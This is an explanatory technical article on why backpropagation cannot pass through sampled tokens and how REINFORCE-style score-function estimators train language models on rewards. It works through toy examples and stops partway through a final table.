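# Why gradients cannot pass through sampled tokens, and how language models are trained on a reward anyway

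## How a language model writes text, and what backpropagation needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for each short piece of text that could come next. To generate text, a computer draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Developers adjust the numbers inside the network, its *weights*, in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text. In the second, the model writes its own text, a grader gives the finished text a single score, and the developers adjust the weights to make high scores more common.

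Backpropagation, the usual procedure for training neural networks, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the outcome. To do this, it needs a derivative at every step between the weights and the outcome. In the second stage, one of those steps is a random draw from a list of text pieces, which has no derivative. Training on such grades still works because the average grade over everything the model might write changes smoothly with the weights, and samples of the model's writing are enough to estimate that change.

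### Tokens, logits and probabilities

The pieces of text are *tokens*, and each model has a fixed list of them, its *vocabulary*. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) puts the typical size at around 100,000. A token is generally smaller than a word and larger than a character, like the prefix "re", but whole words such as "the" and "run" and single characters such as the question mark are also tokens. Software replaces each token with its position in the list, so a text becomes a sequence of whole numbers. There is no token halfway between numbers 4,017 and 4,018, and the tokens at those two positions may be unrelated.

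Whole numbers of this kind are useless for arithmetic, so the network begins with a lookup. Each token selects one column of a learned table, typically between a thousand and ten thousand real numbers long. A stack of layers then combines the columns for all the tokens so far into a single vector s, which summarises the text up to that point. A last layer multiplies s by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b:

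z = Ws + b

The result z holds one raw score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. They can be any real numbers, negative ones included, so they are not yet probabilities. The *softmax* function makes them so:

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives an example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three entries, "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.2, so the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

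Small changes in the logits make small changes in the probabilities. If the logit for "cat" rises from 2.00 to 2.01, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.659 to about 0.661. Small changes in the weights also make small changes in the logits, because the layers consist of multiplications, additions and other operations with known derivatives.

### Writing one token at a time

Generation is a loop.

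1. Run the network on the prompt and whatever the model has written so far, and turn the logits into probabilities.
2. Draw one token at random with those probabilities.
3. Append the token to the text.
4. If the token is a special one that marks the end of the text, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1. (A cap on the length serves as a fallback.)

In the toy case the draw gives "cat" about two times in three, "ball" about one time in four and "car" one time in ten. In nanoGPT, a teaching implementation by Andrej Karpathy, the draw is a single line of code, which passes the probabilities to a function and gets back a whole number, the position of the chosen token in the vocabulary. Users can also divide the logits by a number called the *temperature* before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.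 As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 1.

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it (up to the limit of how much text the model can take in). For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

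Here θ stands for all the weights. This is the chain rule of probability, which is unrelated to the chain rule of calculus used below. It is exact and does not assume that the tokens are independent. If the end token has probability 0.5 after "cat", then the response consisting only of "cat" has probability 0.659 × 0.5, or about 0.33. For long responses the product becomes tiny (a thousand tokens at 0.5 each give roughly 10⁻³⁰¹), so in practice software works with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

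Writing a thousand-token response takes a thousand turns of the loop, because the network cannot process a token until it has been sampled. Once the response exists, however, the network can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in parallel. A computer can therefore calculate the model's probability for a finished text exactly and with little computation, whoever or whatever wrote the text.

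In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is a policy. The letter π stands for *policy*.

### Backpropagation

Training starts from a number that the developers want to make small, the *loss*. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review written for physicists, give the basic recipe, gradient descent:

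θ_new = θ_old − λ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each weight. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly, so a step in the direction opposite the gradient lowers the loss. The step size λ has to be small because the derivatives describe the loss only near the current weights.

One could find the gradient by changing one weight slightly, rerunning the whole calculation, measuring the change in the loss, and repeating this for every weight. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the number of runs grows with the number of weights, which can reach the billions. Rounding errors are another problem.

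Backpropagation gets all the derivatives from one run forwards and one run backwards. It uses the fact that a numerical program, however long, is a chain of elementary operations whose derivatives are known. Take a chain of three steps, in which the weight θ gives x₁, x₁ gives x₂, and x₂ gives the loss L. The chain rule of calculus says

dL/dθ = dL/dx₂ × dx₂/dx₁ × dx₁/dθ

The forward run computes x₁, x₂ and L and keeps the intermediate values in memory. The backward run starts at L, with the leftmost factor, and multiplies by one local derivative after another until it reaches the weight. This saves computation in a real network because many weights feed into the same later steps, and the backward run computes the factors they share only once.

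Backpropagation requires every function in the chain to be differentiable, as Duarte and colleagues state with the formula. Each step contributes one factor to the product that gives the gradient. If a factor does not exist, there is no gradient for any weight that affects the loss only through that step. If a factor is zero, the gradient for those weights is also zero, and gradient descent does not change them.

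### Why pretraining meets no obstacle

Pretraining satisfies the condition without any special effort. The training text is a huge collection of documents, between 1 and 20 trillion tokens by the estimate of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and the loss is the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

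A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to this loss, and an improbable one adds a lot.

Suppose a document continues "The dog chased" with "cat". In the toy case the loss at this position is −log 0.659, or 0.417. Written out in terms of the logits it is

−z_cat + log(exp(z_cat) + exp(z_ball) + exp(z_car))

and its derivatives with respect to the three logits are 0.659 − 1 = −0.341 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car". A step of gradient descent on the logits would push "cat" up and the other two down, each in proportion to the probability it had. The backward run carries these three numbers on into the matrix W, then into the layers below it and finally into the lookup table, and each weight receives its derivative.

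The computer does not draw any tokens during this process. The network produces a distribution over "cat", "ball" and "car", and the loss uses the probability of "cat" because that is the word in the document. The document contains "cat" whatever the weights are, so the word's derivative with respect to the weights is not needed. At the next position, the network reads "The dog chased cat" from the document, even if a draw would have given "car". Researchers call this *teacher forcing*. Because the whole text is available in advance, the network can also process all the positions of a document in parallel.

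### A grade instead of a target

When a language model is trained on a reward, it receives a prompt x and writes a response y by the loop described above. A grader reads the finished response and returns one number, the *reward* R(x, y). There is no longer a document that supplies the correct next token. The only feedback is the reward for the whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, and it doesn't show which tokens were responsible for the score.

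Rewards come mainly from human preferences and from programs that check answers. To use human preferences, developers have people rank several responses to the same prompt, then train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. The reward model scores each response, and its weights stay fixed while the language model learns. A checking program might run unit tests on code or compare a final number with the known solution. Krishnamurthy describes a small example, Karpathy's nanochat, which samples several responses to each problem in a set of school arithmetic exercises, extracts each final answer, and assigns 1.0 if it is right and 0.0 if it is wrong. Such programs can't score a poem or the tone of a conversation, because there is no answer key.

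The reward of a single response depends partly on the luck of the draws. What the developers want to raise is the *expected reward*, the average over all the responses the model might write, each weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

with a further average over the prompts in the training set. The weights θ appear in this formula in one place only, the probabilities. A given response to a given prompt gets the same reward whatever the weights are; what changes is how often the model writes it.

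A very small model shows how J behaves. Let the vocabulary be {A, B}, let every response consist of exactly two tokens, and let the model have one weight θ, which makes each token an A with probability p = σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). (This is the softmax again, for two logits θ and 0.) The reward is 1 for the response AA and 0 for the other three. AA has probability p², so

J(θ) = p² × 1 + (1 − p²) × 0 = p²

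At θ = 0, the probability p is 0.5 and J is 0.25. At θ = 0.1, J is about 0.276, and at θ = 1 it is about 0.534. Each response receives a reward of either 0 or 1, but J increases smoothly as θ grows.

For a real model, the sum has too many terms to write out. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of a hundred tokens. Developers therefore estimate J by sampling. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual method, in which the model writes a response to each of B prompts and the B rewards are averaged. This average approximates J at the current weights but doesn't indicate how to change the weights to increase it.

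Many training recipes also subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. This penalty grows as the model's distribution over responses moves away from that of a frozen reference model, usually a copy made before this stage of training began. It is meant to preserve the abilities the model already had, though Lambert notes that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit it.

The remaining difficulty is that the sampled tokens lie between the weights and the grader. In *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, an introduction for practitioners, Wolfe attributes the difficulty to the grader, because a person's score is a black box and one cannot backpropagate through a person. That is true, but a reward model is an ordinary neural network with derivatives throughout, and training on its scores meets the same difficulty. In pretraining, the text was fixed and the gradient of the loss gave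 the direction in which to change each weight. Here the text itself depends on the weights through a series of random draws, and the grader returns only a number. How should the weights change so that J rises?

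## Why the derivative stops at a sampled token

To find where the derivative gets lost, it helps to draw the whole calculation, from the weights to the reward, as a diagram. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, introduced a diagram for calculations that include random draws. A *stochastic computation graph* consists of nodes joined by arrows, without loops, and has three types of node:

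- Input nodes hold values that come from outside, such as the weights and the prompt.
- Deterministic nodes are ordinary functions of the nodes whose arrows lead into them.
- Stochastic nodes are random draws. Their probabilities depend on the nodes whose arrows lead into them.

### The graph of a response

For a response of T tokens, the inputs are the weights θ and the prompt x. At each position t, the network computes the logits z_t from θ, x and the earlier tokens, so z_t is a deterministic node. The token y_t is sampled from the softmax of those logits, so it is a stochastic node. Arrows go from θ to the logits at every position, from each token to the logits at all later positions, and from every token to the reward R. No arrow goes directly from θ to R, because the grader reads only the prompt and the text.

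A two-token response has three paths from θ to R: one through the first token only, one through the second only, and one through the first and then the second. A response of T tokens has one path for every non-empty set of tokens, which makes 2^T − 1 paths, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred tokens. Every path passes through at least one sampling step. Schulman and colleagues describe such paths as *blocked*. In pretraining, the tokens come from a document, so they are input nodes, and the path from θ through the logits to the loss has no sampling step.

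An unblocked path would appear if the reward for a fixed response itself depended on the weights. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language models to act as judges, spells out the usual assumption that it does not. (A KL penalty breaks this assumption, because its value for a given response depends on the model's own probabilities.)

### Random draws that let a derivative through

A random draw does not always stop the derivative. Suppose that the model draws a number x from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One can write the draw as

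x = μ + σε

where ε comes from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All the randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on μ or σ. For any fixed ε, x is an ordinary function of μ, and its derivative is 1.

Let the reward be x², with μ = 1 and σ = 1. The average reward is μ² + σ², so its slope with respect to μ is 2μ = 2. If ε is 0.5, then x is 1.5 and the derivative of the reward is 2x = 3. If ε is −0.5, then x is 0.5 and the derivative is 1. Averaged over all values of ε, the derivative is 2, which is the correct slope.

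A derivative of this kind, taken with the noise held fixed, is a *pathwise derivative*. (Many authors call the method the reparameterisation trick.) In general notation, with E for the average over the noise and f for the reward, the method relies on the equation

d/dθ E[f(x(ε, θ))] = E[d/dθ f(x(ε, θ))]

On the left is the slope that training needs. On the right is an average of derivatives that backpropagation can compute, one noise value at a time. Schulman and colleagues give the condition for the two to be equal: for every value of the noise, the outcome has to be a continuous function of θ. It may have kinks but no jumps. (The full technical requirements are somewhat stricter, and they refer the reader to a textbook by Glasserman.)

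### The token as a function of logits and noise

The choice of a token can take the same form. The simplest way is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece per token, each as long as the token's probability, and choose the token whose piece contains a uniform random number u. For "The dog chased", "cat" gets the piece from 0 to 0.659, "ball" the piece from 0.659 to 0.901, and "car" the rest. If u is 0.5, the token is "cat".

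Most current software for running language models uses another method, the *Gumbel-max trick*, which *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying what such software has computed, describes as more efficient on graphics processors. The computer draws a separate uniform number uᵢ for every entry i in the vocabulary and turns it into

gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

which has what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest sum of logit and noise:

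y = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + gᵢ)

Ruiz, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSampling*, trace this result to work by Gumbel in 1954. It is exact: each token wins with precisely its softmax probability, although the computer never calculates a softmax. The proof is short. The probability that gᵢ is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). For token i to win with a sum of m, its own sum must be m and all the others must be lower. Multiplying the density for token i by the probabilities for the others gives

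e^(zᵢ − m) × exp(−S e^(−m)), with S = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the integral of this over all m is exp(zᵢ)/S, the softmax.

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and the three uniform numbers are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The noise values are then −0.476, 1.031 and 0.367, and the sums are 1.524, 2.031 and 0.467. "Ball" is sampled because it has the highest sum, although "cat" has the highest logit.

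Because the noise is separate from the logits, one can store and reuse it. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) does this to produce improved versions of students' writing. The method finds noise values that would have led a language model to write the student's text, then changes the prompt to ask for a different score and runs the model again with the same noise. Reusing the noise keeps the new text closer to the original.

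With the noise fixed, the token is a function of the logits. In the example, as the logit for "cat" rises from 2.0, the token stays "ball" until the logit reaches about 2.507, then becomes "cat". This is a *step function*, whose derivative is zero on both sides of the step and does not exist at the step. The logits land exactly on a step with probability zero, so in practice the derivative is always zero. This zero is a factor in the chain rule's product for every blocked path, so backpropagation would give every weight a gradient of zero, whatever the reward.

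According to *DiFR*, two machines that use the same random numbers can in practice sample different tokens because of small numerical differences in how they compute the logits.

### Two tokens and one weight

The two-token model, where AA has a reward of 1 and the expected reward is J = p², shows what the pathwise derivative misses. We can sample from this model with fixed noise by drawing two uniform random numbers and writing A for each number below p and B for each number above it.

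At θ = 0, p is 0.5. If the noise values are 0.3 and 0.6, the response is AB and the reward is 0. Now raise θ to 0.01. The probability p rises to 0.5025, but 0.3 is still below it and 0.6 is still above it. The response is still AB and the reward is still 0, so the pathwise derivative for this noise is 0. Yet J has risen from 0.2500 to about 0.2525. Its slope at θ = 0 is

dJ/dθ = 2p × p(1 − p) = 0.25

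With the noise values 0.3 and 0.6, the response changes to AA only when θ passes 0.405, where p is 0.6. The reward then jumps from 0 to 1. Every pair of noise values produces one such jump, at the θ for which p equals the larger of the two values. J, the average reward over all pairs, is smooth because the jumps for different pairs occur at different values of θ.

When θ goes from 0 to 0.01, the reward changes only for pairs whose larger number lies between 0.5 and 0.5025. About one pair in 400 is like this. For those pairs the reward rises by a full point, which raises the average by about 0.0025, or 0.25 per unit of θ. All of the slope comes from these rare pairs. Smaller steps in θ make them rarer:

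| Rise in θ from 0 | Share of noise pairs whose reward rises from 0 to 1 | Rise in reward per unit of θ, for those pairs | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.56% | 10 | 0.256 |
| 0.01 | 0.251% | 100 | 0.251 |
| 0.001 | 0.0250% | 1,000 | 0.250 |

The product approaches 0.25 as the step shrinks. But for any single pair, a small enough step changes nothing. The pathwise method shrinks the step to zero for each pair and then averages, which gives 0, while the derivative of J is 0.25 because it averages over the pairs before shrinking the step. The two orders give the same result when the continuity condition holds, but here it fails because the reward jumps from 0 to 1.

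In *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness*, Arya, Schauer and colleagues (2022) analyse the same failure for a coin flip that gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average result is p, so its slope with respect to p is 1, but the pathwise derivative is 0 with probability one. To account for the rare jumps between results, their method also computes which other result a tiny rise in p could produce, and how fast the probability of that change grows. At p = 0.6, the probability that a flip that came out as 0 becomes a 1 grows at a rate of 2.5 per unit increase in p. Since 40% of flips come out as 0, the average is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, the correct slope.

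For a program with many draws, the method needs to consider only one jump at a time, because the probability of two jumps at once shrinks with the square of the step, as *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) points out. In the two-token example, both noise values lie between 0.5 and 0.5025 for only one pair in 160,000. The method would still take a lot of computation for a language model. To show how a changed token affects the reward, the model would have to write the rest of the response again from that token, and the grader would have to score it.

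The two-token example is simpler than a real model because its second token is an A with probability p whatever the first token was. A language model computes the second token's probabilities from the first. Suppose the second token is an A with probability 0.5 after an A and 0.9 after a B. If the second noise value is 0.6, the second token is a B when the first is an A, and an A when the first is a B. Changing the first token therefore changes the second, even though the second token's noise stays the same. In a long response, one early change can alter all the text after it, and the reward can change by any amount.

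J is still smooth, because θ affects it only through the probabilities. As *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) notes, the probability distributions common in machine learning are usually smooth functions of their parameters.

### Discrete tokens, random draws and black-box graders

A sampled token is discrete, and that alone is enough to stop the derivative. The draw is also random, and the grader may be a black box. Explanations often conflate these three facts, but their effects differ.

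The bell curve example shows that randomness alone is not the obstacle, and removing it does not help. *Greedy decoding* always picks the token with the largest logit, with no random draw. *FlashHead* (2026), a paper on speeding up a model's last layer, writes this as t = argmax(z), which is still a step function of the logits. In the two-token example, greedy decoding gives AA whenever θ is above 0 and BB whenever it is below, so the reward is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. This is worse than sampling. With random draws, the average reward J is smooth and has a slope of 0.25 at θ = 0, although the pathwise derivative does not capture it. Greedy decoding makes J itself a step function, with no slope at θ = 0.

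Lowering the temperature leads gradually from one situation to the other. At temperature τ, the two-token model writes each A with probability σ(θ/τ). At θ = 1, the slope of J falls from about 0.287 at temperature 1 to about 0.0009 at temperature 0.1.

Many graders are black boxes. In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) train several language-model agents with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one or the final code passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. A test suite has no useful derivative, but the reason they give for not differentiating the reward is that the generated text is discrete. They treat messages between agents the same way. The agent that receives a message is a differentiable neural network, but no derivative passes back through the text to the agent that wrote it.

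A reward model's score is a differentiable function of the embedding vectors it looks up for the tokens, so the score has a derivative with respect to those vectors. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) uses this derivative to move responses towards higher rewards, but it has to replace the tokens with continuous vectors and convert these back into tokens at the end. The gradient for the weights of the model that wrote the tokens has another factor, the derivative of the chosen tokens with respect to those weights, which is zero.

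*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the weights that matter most to a model's safety by taking the derivative of a safety score with respect to each weight. A differentiable judge model supplies the score, but the derivative still can't pass through the model's sampled tokens to reach its weights, so the method replaces the tokens with a continuous approximation (the Gumbel-softmax). It also translates between the two models' vocabularies, since they may divide text into different tokens.

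He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, prove that when the sampled variable is discrete, no weighting of the reward's derivative gives the correct slope for every reward. They consider estimates of the form w(Z) × f′(Z), where Z is the sampled value, f′ is the derivative of the reward function f, and w is a weight that may depend on Z and θ. The average of this estimate must equal the slope of the expected reward for every smooth f. A suitable w exists for the bell curve, and for the slope with respect to μ it is 1. Their proof for discrete variables uses a reward function shaped like a narrow bump over one possible value. The function equals 1 and is level at that value, and it equals 0 at all the others. Its derivative is 0 at every value that can occur, so the estimate is always 0. But the expected reward is the probability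 of the value under the bump, which changes with θ.

Suppose a model samples one token, either A or B, and we place B at 0 on a number line and A at 1. The reward functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x² − 2x³ both give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The expected reward is p, the probability of sampling A, under either function, so training should treat them alike. But the derivative of x is 1 at both tokens, while the derivative of 3x² − 2x³ is 0 at both. The derivatives differ because they depend on how each function behaves between 0 and 1, at points that correspond to no text.

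### The size of the exact sum

If one could write out the full sum that defines J, ordinary backpropagation would give the exact gradient, because the sum involves no sampling. In the two-token example, the sum has only four terms.

For a real model, the number of terms in the sum is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, uses the same count to explain why any training text covers only a vanishingly small share of possible sequences. Ruiz and colleagues give the vocabulary size of two Qwen3 models as 151,936. Rounding to 150,000 gives 22.5 billion two-token responses, and a grader that scored a thousand per second would need about 260 days to score them all. Scoring all three-token responses would take it over 100,000 years. At a hundred tokens the sum has about 10⁵¹⁸ terms, and keeping only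 the ten most likely tokens at each position would still leave 10¹⁰⁰ terms.

Changing one weight slightly and measuring the effect is already too slow for an ordinary loss, and it is even slower here because each measurement of J is a noisy estimate. Arya and colleagues point out that when the estimates before and after the change use independent noise, the variance of the resulting slope is proportional to one over the square of the step. In the two-token example, with a step of 0.01 from θ = 0, reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true slope would take about six million responses at each of the two values of θ. Using the same noise at both values reduces the number needed for this one weight to about 40,000 at each value.

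## Up to 1992: the derivative of the average reward, from samples alone

Measuring J at two nearby values of a weight takes too many responses even for one weight, and a language model has billions. Another method estimates the derivatives for all the weights at once, using only responses sampled at the current weights. It differentiates the probabilities of the responses, not their rewards.

### Origins in simulation research

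The estimate came from fields other than neural networks. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, several groups derived it in the 1960s, among them Miller (1967), who was designing stable nuclear reactors, and Rubinstein (1969), who worked on optimisation by random simulation. In the 1980s researchers applied the estimate to simulated queues. Glynn (1990), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation for Stochastic Systems*, gives the example of a computer whose processor sends each job to one of two devices of different speeds. A fraction θ of the jobs goes to the first device, and the designer wants the θ that minimises the average time a job spends in the system. Each job goes to one device or the other, just as a sampled token is either A or B, but the average time changes smoothly with θ.

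In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) derived the estimate for neural networks with random units and called it REINFORCE. He had presented parts of the work in reports and conference papers since 1986. He cites none of the simulation research, which is why the method has several names. Rubinstein and Kreimer called it the score function method in 1983, Glynn and others called it the likelihood ratio method, and people who train language models mostly say REINFORCE or policy gradients.

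### The derivation

The expected reward for a prompt x is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y)

The weights appear only in the probabilities, so differentiating gives

∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π_θ(y | x)

This sum is exact, but it has one term for every possible response, and sampling can't estimate it in this form. An average over samples estimates a sum in which each term is multiplied by the probability of drawing that response. Here the multipliers are derivatives of probabilities, which can't serve as probabilities themselves because some are negative and they add up to zero.

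Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability of the response solves this:

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) × R(x, y) × ∇π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)

The derivative of log f is f′/f, so the last factor is the gradient of the log-probability:

∇J = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)]

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself writes. To estimate it, the model writes N responses, a grader gives each a reward, and the computer averages reward times gradient:

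ĝ = (1/N) Σₙ R(x, yₙ) ∇log π_θ(yₙ | x)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly ∇J, even when N is 1. Statisticians call the vector ∇log π the *score*, which is unrelated to the score a grader gives. The whole expression is called the *score-function estimator*.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) explain in a parenthesis in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that the division by π compensates for how often each response is sampled. Suppose a model writes one token, which is A with probability p = σ(θ) = 0.9 and B otherwise. As θ rises, the probability of A grows at a rate of p(1 − p) = 0.09 and the probability of B shrinks at the same rate. But A is sampled nine times as often as B, so a plain average over samples would give the change in A nine times the weight. Dividing each rate by the token's probability gives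 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, so both changes count equally in the average.

The estimator does not need the derivative of the sampled text with respect to the weights, which backpropagation could not supply. Once the model has written a response, the text is fixed, and the estimator differentiates only the probability of that text, which is a smooth function of the weights.

Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, derives the same formula differently. If responses are sampled at fixed weights θ₀, one can estimate the average reward at other weights θ by multiplying each reward by π_θ(y) / π_θ₀(y), the likelihood ratio that gives the method its name. This ratio corrects for how much more or less often the response would occur at θ. The samples don't depend on θ, and the ratio is an ordinary function of it, so the estimate can be differentiated with respect to θ. At θ = θ₀ the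 ratio equals 1, and its gradient is the score.

### Conditions

The probabilities have to be differentiable in the weights, as they are with a softmax on top of a neural network. The derivation also moves the derivative inside the sum. This step is always valid for a language model with a finite vocabulary and a cap on length, because the number of possible responses is finite. For continuous variables, it requires some technical conditions, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* lists.

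The set of possible outcomes must not depend on the weights. The same survey gives a standard counterexample, in which x is uniform between 0 and θ and the reward is x itself. The average reward is θ/2, so its slope is ½, but the estimator gives −½. When θ rises, values just above the old θ become possible, and samples drawn at the old θ contain no information about them. The softmax avoids this because it gives every token a probability above zero.

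The reward can be almost anything. It can be discontinuous, and it can come from a test suite or a person without anyone knowing how the grader arrived at it. It can also be random, as when two people grade the same response differently. Williams defines the objective as an average over the randomness of both the reward and the network. However, the derivation assumes that the reward for a given response does not depend on the weights, and a KL penalty breaks this assumption.

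The estimator uses only the values of the reward, so it avoids the problem that He and Wu found with derivatives of the reward. A gets the same reward from the reward function x as from 3x² − 2x³, and so does B, so the estimator gives the same result for both functions. Its average is p × 1 × (1 − p), which is the correct slope of p with respect to θ.

### REINFORCE

Williams considered networks in which each unit produces a random output. One of his main examples is a unit that outputs 1 with probability p = σ(s) and 0 otherwise, where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. The score for the weight on input xⱼ is (y − p)xⱼ, where y is the output. After each trial the network receives one number, the reward r, and every weight w changes by

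Δw = α (r − b) × (score for w)

Here α is a step size and b is a number that does not depend on the unit's output. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for this formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is α, the offset reinforcement is r − b, and the characteristic eligibility is the score. (The choice of b affects only the noise in the estimate.)

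His main theorem is that if all the weights have the same step size α, their average change is α times the gradient of the expected reward. If the step sizes differ but are all positive, the average change still points in a direction that increases the expected reward, unless the gradient is zero.

The theorem covers only the average change from one trial, so it does not guarantee where a long series of changes ends up. Williams gives the example of a single unit that chooses between two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, b = 0 and a suitable step size. The average change always favours the better action, but the unit can still settle permanently on the worse one, because an early run of lucky rewards may make the worse action so likely that the unit almost never tries the other. He compares this to a random walk that drifts to the right but stops for good at a barrier on either end, so some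 walks end at the left barrier.

Williams also showed how to combine the method with backpropagation, using the score formula only at the random units. When random output units sit on top of ordinary layers, one computes the derivative of the log-probability at the outputs and backpropagates it through those layers. He noted that derivatives can also pass directly through a unit whose output is drawn from a bell curve, which gives the pathwise derivative, but not through a unit that outputs 0 or 1, where the score formula is needed.

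### From a response to its tokens

The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score of the response is a sum as well:

∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σₜ ∇log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The estimate from one response is therefore the reward multiplied by the sum of the token scores:

ĝ = R(x, y) × Σₜ ∇log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Glynn's paper gives the corresponding sum for a simulation that moves at random from state to state, with one term per move. Williams derives it for a network that runs for k steps and receives one reward at the end, and calls the method *episodic REINFORCE*. He treats the network as k copies, one per step, that share the same weights. Changing a weight changes it in every copy, so the derivative with respect to that weight is the sum of the derivatives with respect to each copy of it. The same reasoning applies to a language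 model, because it uses the same weights at every position.

No derivative passes from one token to the next. When the computer calculates the score of the fifth token, the first four are constants, just as they are when the text comes from a document. An early token's influence on later ones affects the estimate only through the reward.

In practice, once the response has its reward, the computer runs the network over the whole text, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and backpropagates.

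### The gradient at the logits

At one position, with logits zᵢ and a sampled token y, the log-probability is

log π(y) = z_y − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term has derivative 1 with respect to the logit of the sampled token and 0 with respect to the others. The second term has derivative −exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is minus the softmax probability of token i. So

∂log π(y)/∂zᵢ = 1 − π(i) if i is the sampled token, and −π(i) otherwise

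As a vector over the vocabulary, this is a 1 in the position of the sampled token and 0 elsewhere (a *one-hot* vector), minus the vector of probabilities. Its entries add up to zero. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the resulting update of the logits as

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + η A (1[i = y] − π(i))

where η is the step size, 1[i = y] is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, and A is the multiplier, which in plain REINFORCE is the reward.

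Suppose the model continues "The dog chased" with "ball" and the response gets a reward of 1. The score at the logits is −0.659 for "cat", +0.758 for "ball" and −0.099 for "car". The next table shows the effect of a step of size 0.1 for this reward and for a reward of −1.

| Token | Probability before | After a reward of 1 | After a reward of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.659 | 0.632 | 0.685 |
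| ball (sampled) | 0.242 | 0.268 | 0.219 |
| car | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.097 |

With the positive reward, "ball" gains probability and "cat" loses it. The logit of "car" falls, but its probability rises slightly because the logit of "cat" falls much further. With the negative reward, "ball" loses probability to "cat", and so does "car", by a small amount. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the general rule that after a negative update, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely token therefore gets the largest increase, unless it was the one sampled.

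The size of the push also depends on how unlikely the token was. The derivative of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, which is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) and *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) both derive this formula. The second title refers to the concern that an unlikely token, when sampled, can contribute far more to the gradient than the predictable tokens around it.

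The table treats the three logits as if each could change independently. Training a real network changes its weights, which determine the logits at every position and for every prompt, so an update based on one response also shifts probabilities elsewhere. Backpropagation computes the gradient for the weights, starting from the one-hot-minus-probabilities vector at each position multiplied by the reward. Pretraining uses the same calculation, but without the reward and with the opposite sign.

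### The two-token example

In the two-token model, the score with respect to θ is 1 − p for an A and −p for a B. At θ = 0, these scores are +0.5 and −0.5.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Sum of token scores | Reward × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
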